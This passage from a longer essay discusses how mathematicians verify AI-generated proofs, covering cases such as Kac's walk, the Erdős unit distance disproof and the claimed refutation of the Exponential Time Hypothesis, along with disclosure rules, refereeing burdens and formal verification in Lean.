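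The 99% is how confident the referees were after checking part of the proof, and the journal published the proof in 2005 on that basis. Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalize the proof so that a computer could check all of it, which the twelve referees had given up trying to do. He and his collaborators completed the formal verification in 2014.

A machine checked the longest recent proof before any person could. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one reader about 74 years at 1,000 lines a day. A day later, the organizations behind Lean and its library Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody could have read it by then, so their confidence must rest on Lean's kernel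 and on the formal statement, which is short enough for a person to check.

### A single author: Kac's walk

Liu (2026), a statistician at the University of North Carolina, had time to only partly check the proof in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*. Kac's walk generates a random rotation of n-dimensional space. Each step picks two of the n coordinates at random and rotates the plane they span by a random angle. Liu asked how many steps it takes for the distribution of the result to be close to the uniform distribution, meaning that the two distributions give nearly the same probability to every event.

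Half of the answer, the lower bound, is easy to check. A rotation of n-dimensional space has N = n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For any fixed sequence of planes, the result of t steps depends on only t angles. If t is less than N, the possible results form a set of zero volume among all rotations, just as a surface has zero volume in space. The walk is certain to be in this set, while a uniformly random rotation is in it with probability zero, so the two distributions are as far apart as possible. The walk therefore needs at least N steps, which is about n²/2.

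The other half is the claim that a constant times n² steps are enough. Natesh Pillai and Aaron Smith had proved earlier in 2026 that order n² log n steps suffice, and Liu's theorem removes the logarithm with an argument of more than 80 pages. Liu found the argument in about three days of intensive work with OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent about one more day on repairs and consistency checks. At two pages a day, reading it would take about 40 working days, about ten times as long as finding and repairing it.

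Liu reviewed the theorem statement, the cited sources, the overall structure, the main reductions and how the results depend on one another. A complete line-by-line check of several technical derivations was still in progress on 29 August 2026, the date of the paper. Liu therefore calls the paper a "preliminary proof report", takes responsibility for its contents and promises to record corrections and the progress of the human check in later versions.

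A review of the structure can catch a circular argument or a missing case. But the false theorem about hashing had a sound structure and failed because of one invalid inference. Liu's argument is largely a chain from an algebraic identity through a series of estimates to the bound on the number of steps. If the unfinished part contained 40 lemmas and each had an independent 2% chance of a fatal error, the whole chain would hold with probability 45%.

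Other evidence makes the proof somewhat more likely to be correct. Codex ran parallel agents that tried to find faults, and counterexamples led Liu to remove some claims that were too strong. Exact computations confirmed some of the finite algebra, and a collaborator ran two audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu writes that none of this replaces a human check, and treats agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further, not as proof. This is right, because AI reviewers often make the same errors.

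An outside specialist could finish the check, but even an expert on random walks would have to learn new vocabulary first. The paper is full of terms such as "Ricci debit", "packetless cell" and "passive singleton runs", which no textbook explains and most of which seem to be specific to it. The argument also relies on two other papers from 2026, one by Pillai and Smith and one by the same pair with a third author. A full check includes comparing the theorems in those papers with what Liu uses.

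If Liu's argument fails, the earlier upper bound of order n² log n is unaffected unless the error lies in something the two proofs share. A reader who needs only that weaker bound can cite Pillai and Smith without relying on the unfinished check.

### A group: Erdős's unit distance conjecture

A proof can also be foreign to the field where the question arose. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could improve on the exponent 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Its proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive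 number.

Erdős's own construction shows why number theory is relevant. Two grid points are √m apart if their horizontal and vertical differences, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = m. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns this distance into 1, so an m with many solutions gives many pairs of points at distance 1. The equation has four solutions for m = 1 and 32 for m = 1,105. This is because 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes splits into two factors in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor from each prime gives 2³ = 8 products, and multiplying each of them by 1, −1, i or −i gives all 32 solutions.

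The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it relies on the theory of infinite class field towers, a deep part of algebraic number theory. Few people who work on unit distances know that theory, but a geometer could check how a suitable number system yields the points while a number theorist checks that such systems exist.

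Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper that explains the argument and gives its background. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers and Thomas Bloom, who runs the index of Erdős problems, contributed to the paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts thought the result would have been less convincing without people to "clean up" the AI's work. Bloom wrote that people still had a vital role in digesting and improving the proof. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say whether each of the nine read every step or whether they divided the proof among themselves.

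The original proof did not give a value for δ. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ = 0.014 works, which gives later readers a specific number to recalculate. This value also implies that nobody could have tested the result by counting distances. Erdős's grid gives roughly n^(1 + 0.69/log log n) pairs, with natural logarithms. The guaranteed n^1.014 is larger only when log log n exceeds about 49, which means n has more than 10²⁰ digits.

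The group helped mathematicians understand the proof as well as trust it. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught them anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told Scientific American that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress on it. That belief may also have helped the check, since people who expect a conjecture to be true have good reason to look hard for errors in a disproof.

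### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many more people have helped check a claimed result about 3-SAT, a problem in theoretical computer science. An instance of 3-SAT has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps.

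In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time. An algorithm that takes 1.3ⁿ steps would be compatible with ETH, since 1.3ⁿ is about 2^(0.38n) and ε could be smaller than 0.38. To refute ETH, one would have to show that 3-SAT can be solved in O(2^(εn)) time for every ε > 0.

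On 26 October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had done this, with algorithms that run in time

2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

The ratio of this exponent to n tends to zero, but extremely slowly. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) calculate that if the constant hidden in the O is 3, the bound is better than 2ⁿ only for n above about 10¹²⁶. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof of a sharper bound for formulas with at most a fixed number of conditions per variable. That proof guarantees no gain over exhaustive search until the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. No experiment could therefore confirm the running time that refutes ETH, although a program could test whether the algorithm gives correct answers on small formulas.

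### A map of the sixty-page proof

OpenAI's proof is about sixty pages long, and Dias and Lima explain one of its two methods using only school-level polynomials. The method counts the solutions of a formula. For example, a formula might combine two rules about three switches, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Each rule has the value 1 if a setting of the switches obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two values for each setting and adding the products over all eight settings gives 5, the number of settings that obey both rules.

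Because both rules involve switch 2, nobody can count the solutions of each rule separately and multiply. The method gets around this with an extra variable T:

1. In the second rule, replace switch 2 by the blend (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3. The total becomes 5 − 2T.
2. Set T = 1. The second rule now involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into two separate ones with 3 solutions and 1 solution. The total is 3 × 1 = 3.
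3. Find the slope of the line at T = 1, which is −2.
4. Follow the line back to T = 0, where it gives 5, the answer to the original problem.

For a large formula, the line becomes a polynomial of high degree. The algorithm must evaluate this polynomial and several of its derivatives at many values of T where the formula nearly splits. Most of the proof shows that this takes time well below 2ⁿ.

A reader who follows the example knows what the sixty pages are meant to achieve and where the difficulty lies. They still have to check all sixty pages, but they have less background to learn and can find the key steps sooner.

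### Who has checked the refutation

Enter reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the Lean version confirms a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, but one that would still refute ETH. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the exponent in the Lean version as O(n (log log n)²/√log n), which has one more factor of log log n than the paper's.

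That is the exponent of the method with the extra variable T, which Dias and Lima say is in the body of OpenAI's paper. The announced bound comes from a different method in an appendix. The Lean proof therefore seems to cover the first method but not the second.

Anthropic's model found a faster algorithm on the same day as OpenAI's. The company's Lean proof covers its main theorem, but AI models wrote the code, and other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the paper. Anthropic said that no person was known to have checked that comparison. Totó Busnello, a volunteer, has since read the formal statements from both companies but did not compare them with the papers.

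Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine while the papers described an ordinary computer. On 6 November he reported machine checks that connect the two. According to Novaknown, some of the connecting steps are still in prose, and Toledo notes that a person still has to read the hypothesis as written in Lean and judge whether it is the standard one.

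Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), are organizing a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. OpenAI recruited Williams, who brought in the other two, though a panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies against choosing reviewers in advance. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long doubted ETH and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised.

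The three wrote that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". They asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. By 28 November they had issued no report and set no date for one, but had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year. Impagliazzo told *Science* that he was not yet completely certain of the result.

Presentation affects how much work a proof takes to check. Novaknown, drawing on *Science*, reports that OpenAI's original version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. At two pages a day, a specialist would still need about 30 working days to check the sixty pages.

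A month without a known error is only modest evidence that a proof of this kind is correct. László Babai's fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure, stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis. Babai fixed the error within days.

Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted an 18-page proof, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. This may make the review much easier, because a specialist could read the proof in about nine days and would need to consult few other sources. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, and they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions, formalize sketches and edit the text. They therefore probably understand why their proof works much better than someone who is given a finished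 proof.

A full check of their paper would settle whether ETH is false, even if nobody finished reading the companies' papers. It would not show that those papers are correct, and anyone who needs the companies' exact running time would still have to check its derivation.

The evidence that ETH is false seems strong. Two companies have Lean proofs of bounds that would each refute ETH, a person has read both formal statements, and there is now a short proof built largely on human ideas. The two machine-written proofs may share their main idea, so they are weaker evidence than two independent proofs. But for ETH to be true, both would have to be wrong, or their formal definitions would have to be faulty in a way that several readers had missed. By late November, nobody had reported a full check of either company's paper.

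### How later papers rely on the refutation

By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger. These papers typically prove that if ETH holds, no algorithm can solve some problem faster than a certain bound. If ETH is false, such a theorem is still true, but we can no longer use it to conclude anything about how fast the problem can be solved. No one has to retract it, because its authors stated the assumption. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said around 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

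Authors who now write about the refutation have to decide how much to rely on it. Dias and Lima call it "claimed" in their title and say that they accept OpenAI's proofs without assessing them. This commits them to describing the proofs accurately. Their theorems about the limits of one method do not depend on the refutation. If the proof they analysed is wrong, the constants they extracted would describe a faulty proof, as they warn readers.

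*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, by the MIT Hardness Group (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), has the most confident wording. It states that ETH "is false" and proposes replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under that hypothesis, for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides every formula of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

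Many old results still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly weaker exponents. For example, ETH rules out algorithms that take 2^(o(√n)) time for 3-SAT formulas whose diagrams can be drawn without crossing lines. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out algorithms that take 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) time for these formulas.

The group's statement commits it to more than its theorems require, but the risk is mainly to its title and introduction, with hardly any to its mathematics. Brunner and colleagues prove what follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and none of those proofs uses the claim that ETH is false. If the refutation failed and ETH were true, the Satisfiability Hypothesis would also be true, because it is the weaker assumption. The theorems would then be correct but less useful, since ETH would give stronger ones.

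*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) does need the refutation. A nondeterministic machine can guess at every step and accepts if some sequence of guesses works. An ordinary machine can simulate t of its steps by trying every sequence, which takes 2^(O(t)) time. Strassle and Subercaseaux prove that 2^(O(t/√log t)) is enough, which settles a conjecture of Lipton. They start from an upper bound of 2^(O(n/√log n)) on the time needed for 3-SAT with n variables and O(n) conditions. They label this bound "Fact 1.1" and attribute it to the two companies.

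| Paper | Wording | What would lose its proof if the refutation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dias and Lima | "claimed", taken at face value | None of the limits on the method, though the constants would describe a faulty proof |
| Brunner and colleagues | "is false" | No theorem, but the main reason for the paper |
| Strassle and Subercaseaux | "Fact" | The main theorem |

By using the word "fact", Strassle and Subercaseaux commit themselves to more than the claim that ETH is false. They need a specific running time, sharper than those in the two theorems that Novaknown lists as verified in Lean. To get the full strength of their main theorem, they also cite a result from the appendix of OpenAI's paper and an analogous result from Anthropic's. OpenAI's Lean proof does not seem to cover the appendix result.

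They could have relied on less. Another of their theorems converts any algorithm that solves 3-SAT with O(n) conditions in 2^(O(n/s(n))) time into a simulation that takes 2^(O(t log s(t)/s(t))) time. The bound in OpenAI's Lean proof corresponds to s(n) = √log n/(log log n)². Inserting this gives

2^(O(t (log log t)³/√log t)).

This is slightly slower than in the main theorem, but the exponent divided by t still tends to zero, which is all that Lipton's conjecture requires. The conjecture would therefore still be settled if the only error were in the appendix.

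The conversion theorem is also the best model for using an unchecked result, because it states exactly what it assumes and stays true whatever the reviewers find. If a paper instead states the assumption as a fact, a later paper can cite its main theorem without mentioning OpenAI, Anthropic or 3-SAT. If someone then finds an error in the refutation, the later paper's authors may not realize that it affects them.

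## Authors' responsibility, disclosure and refereeing

People who rely on a published theorem usually assume that its authors checked the proof. In September 2026, nine mathematicians made this expectation explicit in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which advises AI companies on releasing mathematical results. They wrote that a paper's authors should understand the argument, have verified its correctness themselves, and take full responsibility for the content.

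Someone who writes a proof without a model normally understands it, verifies it and takes responsibility for it. When a model writes the proof, a person can take responsibility for it without having understood or verified any of it.

### What a signature commits an author to

"Full responsibility" can mean that the author promises to answer questions, correct errors and withdraw the paper if the proof fails. Anyone can make that promise without reading every line of the proof. The phrase can also mean that the author has already done what a careful author does before publishing a proof, which includes checking all of it.

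The promise is worth less from someone who doesn't understand the proof. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* reports that a reviewer found a significant flaw in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that Wiles spent another year fixing it. He had already worked on the proof for seven years, so he was probably the best person to fix it. An author who accepted a model's proof without understanding it might have to ask the model for a new argument, and would be no more able to judge the new argument than the original.

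Mathematicians already take responsibility for pages they haven't checked when they write joint papers. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that on a paper with 20 authors, each may understand only their own part. "Nobody understands the whole thing. And that's fine," he said. But each part of such a paper has at least one author who understands it, while a machine-written proof may have parts that nobody has read carefully.

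So an author can take full responsibility for a proof without personally checking all of it, but only in the weaker sense of promising to answer for the result. That seems acceptable if the paper identifies the parts that nobody has checked. If it doesn't, readers will reasonably assume that the author has checked the whole proof.

### Rules at arXiv, journals and conferences

Publishers mostly wrote their first rules on language models in 2023, when they were more worried about text written by AI than about proofs found by it. That January, arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their preprints, told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and not to list it as an author. It also reminded them that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, however they were produced. The policy does not explicitly require a human to verify each step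 of a proof.

The publishers of the main theory conferences had similar rules. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the STOC proceedings, allowed AI-generated content in 2023 if the paper fully disclosed it, and held the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. The IEEE, which publishes the FOCS proceedings, asked authors to state in the acknowledgments which AI system they had used, which sections used its output and how much it had contributed. STOC, FOCS, SODA and ITCS each issue a new call for papers every year, so authors have to read the current one.

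Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones Mathematicae*, asked authors to document their use of a language model in the paper. Elsevier, which publishes *Advances in Mathematics*, asked for a declaration and also told authors to review and edit the output carefully. This instruction comes closer to requiring human verification, but Elsevier wrote it for authors using AI to help with prose, and a careful edit is much less than a full check of a proof.

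An editor can reject a paper that breaches the rules, or retract it after publication, but undisclosed AI use is hard to discover. A researcher who rewrites a model's proof in their own words may believe that a rule about "generated content" no longer applies. Jason Rute wrote in the Lean Zulip thread that he had met a mathematics PhD in 2025 who got a key idea for his thesis problem from a language model and didn't want to admit it because he feared people would look down on him.

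### The Leiden Declaration

The most widely endorsed statement on these questions is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. A working group of 16 people wrote it in the eight months after a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and it has more than 2,600 signatories.

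Under the declaration, responsibility for correct arguments and complete, accurate citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". It asks each author to do three things that bear on checking:

- include a section in the paper that discloses the tools and computing resources used;
- make the referee's work easier with precise references, and with formal proofs where feasible;
- search actively for the sources of a model's ideas, and say so in the paper if a satisfactory attribution is impossible.

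The declaration urges professional organizations to set standards for machine-assisted results. Its suggestions include human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, and outside review before submission. It does not require authors to have read every step, and leaves that kind of rule to the organizations. None of this is binding and the declaration has no penalties, so its practical effect depends on whether journals and societies write the suggestions into their own rules.

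Mathematicians also disagree about how much an author should disclose. In the Lean Zulip thread, Terence Tao suggested sharing the prompts and conversations, which he thought might answer some of the criticism of how people use AI. Niels Voss replied that this would be like publishing one's search history, most of which is noise. Peter Woit of Columbia University wants more disclosure than Tao suggested. In *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), he compares AI-assisted mathematics to experimental science, where a paper has to describe the apparatus as well as the result. He wants to know which agents produced a proof, what data they were trained on, and which prompts they received and when.

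Woit's standard would help other researchers learn the method and settle disputes about priority, but a list of prompts does little to help a referee check whether a step in the proof is correct. In the Lean Zulip thread, Timothy Chow drew a more useful distinction between checks that authors should simply do and checks they should also report. Authors should always verify that the references a model supplies exist, but saying so only clutters the paper. If they did an intricate calculation in two different ways, the paper should mention it because that helps readers judge the evidence.

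### AGMAI's advice to the companies

AGMAI addresses the companies that produce proofs in bulk. According to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI approached some of the group's future members about an external advisory board, and with OpenAI's agreement they set up an independent group instead. The nine members include Tim Gowers, Ravi Vakil, Melanie Matchett Wood, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that members receive no money and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* calls the panel OpenAI's creation, which seems wrong, though the group would not exist without OpenAI's approach.

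More than 600 people answered AGMAI's survey before the group published its recommendations on 29 September. AGMAI says a "clear plurality" of respondents, which need not be a majority, supported them. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Under its recommendations, a mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company should still release it as soon as possible, but must do much more work first and then help pay for mathematicians to understand it.

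OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts came a week later. International Business Times Australia and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* describe what it contained, which matches only part of the advice:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | Withheld |
| Prompts | Withheld |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | Provided for some results |
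| Cost of computation | Estimates of computing resources |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the problems attempted |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | About 300 results |

The requests about failures and formal proofs matter most to someone deciding how far to trust a manuscript.

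In a reply the next day, the Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole arrangement and said OpenAI had ignored the group's central premise by continuing to test problems on internal models. AHM (2026) called the release of over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

### Early access for selected experts

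OpenAI disclosed the three results it announced on 26 October in different ways. It published the mathematics result for anyone to explain, published the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis but chose the reviewers itself, and gave the Yang–Mills proof only to David Gross's committee.

OpenAI had several reasons for involving selected experts. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explained that the pace of progress had surprised its mathematicians and led to discussions about how to prepare the field. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the experts were to write explanations and make sure that earlier researchers received credit. The experts would get credit for their own write-ups, and OpenAI would claim no academic credit for the models' discoveries. Because of the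 work's "length and complexity", OpenAI had also delayed the Yang–Mills announcement until the Lean formalization was complete, according to a passage quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

AGMAI then advised companies not to give selected people priority access. According to UA.News, it named three risks: unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. Someone who sees a proof a month early gets a month's head start on follow-up papers. The public may also treat a famous reviewer's name as an endorsement, which the reviewers of the refutation explicitly disclaimed. A company that picks its own reviewers can avoid its harshest critics, even unintentionally. AGMAI preferred open publication in scientific repositories, with funding for experts to analyse the results.

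IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), relaying interviews by The Verge, reports a more practical complaint from many researchers, who wanted the whole community to focus on the heavy work of verification and asked why OpenAI was adding a barrier by choosing the experts itself.

The committee on Yang–Mills theory gave the best argument for a delay. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. The committee members compare a short delay to arXiv's practice of holding submissions for a few days while moderators look at them.

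A commenter on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* replied that the comparison fails because OpenAI had already publicized its claims. The commenter thought the right analogy was moderators who post extraordinary titles and abstracts but withhold the papers. Woit adds that secrecy left misleading claims unchallenged for a month. OpenAI had announced "a unified completion of the Standard Model", and once Woit could see the manuscript, he objected that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires.

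The critics seem to have the better case. The committee's check was valuable, but it didn't depend on keeping the proof from everyone else, and outsiders could have raised Woit's objection on the first day. The committee came to agree in part. It wrote that a group that applies a policy on delays should not also set it, and on 25 November it released all its remaining material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems.

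### How cheap proofs move work to referees

Writing a wrong proof used to take almost as much effort as writing a right one, which limited how many wrong proofs a referee saw. ChatGPT's ten solutions for First Proof cost about $12 each. OpenAI said the October manuscripts took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time per result, according to International Business Times Australia. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a specialist needs seven working days to check a ten-page proof. At that rate, one specialist would need about 22 years to check all 722 manuscripts if they averaged ten pages.

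Someone has to do this work, and an author who skips it passes it on. Suppose that models produce 100 ten-page proofs, half of them right, that every submitted paper goes to two referees, and that each check takes seven days:

| | Papers submitted | Authors' days | Referees' days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors submit everything | 100 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Authors check first and miss 10% of the wrong proofs | 55 | 700 | 770 | 1,470 |

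The total barely changes, but in the second case the authors do nearly half the work. If only 20 of the 100 proofs were right, checking first would leave 28 papers for the referees and cut the total to 1,092 days. Real checkers can stop at the first fatal error, which lowers all these figures. But authors still have the same incentive to skip checking, because an author who submits everything spends no time on it and loses little when a referee rejects a paper.

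Referees have also lost a quick way to screen out bad papers by their writing. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, but "AI has broken that signal". An editor who could once reject a hopeless manuscript after reading a page may now need an expert to recognize one.

Wrong papers that get through also waste readers' time. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns in the Indian Express article *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that inaccurate drafts are easy to produce and that their errors will probably spread as people build on them.

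Chow noted in the Lean Zulip thread that arXiv's computer science section had begun to reject review articles and position papers because language models make them so easy to write. A rule based on the type of paper cannot screen out wrong proofs, because wrong and correct proofs both appear in research articles.

Formal proofs can also overwhelm reviewers. After his project on Chebyshev polynomials, Eric Vergo asked whether Lean's users could handle ten such submissions a day, or a thousand. Kim Morrison proposed a standard layout in reply. One file would contain only the main statement and use nothing outside Mathlib, and a second would contain only the theorem that proves it. A program could confirm that a project has this form before anyone looked at it. A reviewer would then read one short file instead of thousands of lines. This layout moves some of the work back to the author, and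 a journal could adopt it fairly easily.

### Three positions on when to publish

Some mathematicians want authors to publish only what they can explain. AGMAI has this rule for ordinary papers, and Rute suggested something similar in the Lean Zulip thread. He wrote that when someone believes a fact because an AI stated it, the first solution is to "give a rigorous proof yourself and understand all the details". He also asked whether a proof that authors found with AI and do understand would become folklore, known to specialists but impossible to cite, if they weren't allowed to publish it. Strictly requiring authors to understand their proofs creates a similar problem. If an author can't publish a correct proof because they don't understand it, other people can't learn from it or repair it.

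A second position is to publish once a formal certificate exists and explain the proof later. OpenAI followed this order for Yang–Mills theory, and Buckmaster and Alpöge also had a certificate before they could explain their proof. Tao told Live Science that forcing AI output into a formally verified language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but wrong proofs. In the same article, Marc Lackenby of Oxford imagined an AI system that proposes, tests and verifies a proof by itself. He said "You've proved something" in that case, but wondered what the point would be.

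In the experience of the committee on Yang–Mills theory, the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced, "not whether the formal proof is valid". An author who publishes as soon as Lean accepts the proof may have skipped this check, which only a person can do.

The third option is to publish early, with an exact statement of what someone has checked. The committee did this in its November release, writing that "each item is marked as unassessed" and that it had included the problems its members already knew about. Liu's single-author paper on Kac's walk does the same. AGMAI allows something similar for formal proofs. Where formalization would take too long, the company should state clearly how much of the paper the formalization covers.

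Goldberg's warning applies most directly to this position, because an honest label doesn't stop a wrong result from cluttering the literature. Later authors can also drop the label when they cite the theorem, as Strassle and Subercaseaux did with the companies' bound.

Specialists can ignore a labelled preprint or volunteer to check it, whereas refereeing a journal submission takes two or three people days of unpaid work. The third position therefore seems right for preprints, provided that the author has checked enough to have good reason to believe the result. For journals the first is better, perhaps with an exception when the proof has a certificate, people have compared the certified statement with the paper, and the author admits to not understanding the rest.

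### Is it a double standard to require Lean only for AI proofs?

Emily Riehl proposes requiring formal verification of machine-generated proofs but not of human ones. Chow, who thinks the origin of a vetted argument is irrelevant, first worried that this was a double standard, but later became less sure that a double standard was bad. He wrote in the Lean Zulip thread that most mathematicians see no value in proof assistants but loathe proofs by language models, and that this loathing might persuade them to adopt proof assistants.

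That argument is about tactics. Riehl defends the higher standard as deliberate, because a human proof comes with more evidence than its text contains. Her point can be made precise with the formula from the section on dialogue. Suppose that 90% of the proofs a specialist submits are right, and that a referee accepts every right proof and misses 10% of the wrong ones. An accepted proof is then right with probability 98.9%. If only half of machine-written proofs are right, the same referee's acceptance gives 91%. Reaching 98.9% would require a miss rate of about 1.1%. Few human readers could promise that, but requiring a Lean proof of a carefully checked statement would probably achieve it. The stricter check would then give readers the same confidence in both kinds of theorem.

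One commenter on Woit's post pointed out that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and another asked why people demand more of a language model than of other people. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to understand what the new tools are doing to their field, and that his proposal was not about reproducibility. That aim is a reason to ask for disclosure, but not to ask for a proof in Lean.

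Chow's other objections are harder to answer. He doubts that anyone can cleanly separate human from machine proofs. He once sat on a committee that awarded a prize for the proof of the q-TSPP conjecture, a counting formula in combinatorics. The proof relied on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program whose source code is secret, and when he tried to run everything he had to email one of the authors for a missing component. The proof was partly human and partly machine-generated, and it is unclear whether the new policy would have counted it as a real proof.

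He also expects most people to lie about using a model if admitting it means months of work with a proof assistant and hiding it takes no effort. Formalization has become much cheaper since he wrote this in November 2025, so authors are probably less tempted now, but those without Lean experience or a large computing budget would still be tempted. Tao added that widespread secret use would make it harder for mathematicians to criticize amateurs who flood the field with bad AI-generated papers.

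Both problems come from tying the rule to who found the proof. A journal could instead ask whether the signing author has fully checked the proof, and require a formal proof only of the parts that no author has checked. The short lemma in Rute's example, which a model found and the author understands, would need no Lean code, while an eighty-page argument that no author has read would need a great deal, even if a person had written it. An author could still lie about having checked a proof, but a referee who suspects this can ask why a particular step holds, which is much easier than proving that the author used a chatbot.

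Tao and Riehl both favour a less demanding version of this, in which authors formalize only part of a paper. Tao suggests formalizing one particularly intricate part and assuming the preparatory lemmas, which the author would justify in the usual way. Riehl wants authors to take back some of the burden from readers by formalizing their most delicate arguments, so that the prose can concentrate on the main ideas. Both suggestions would help as much with human proofs as with AI-generated ones.
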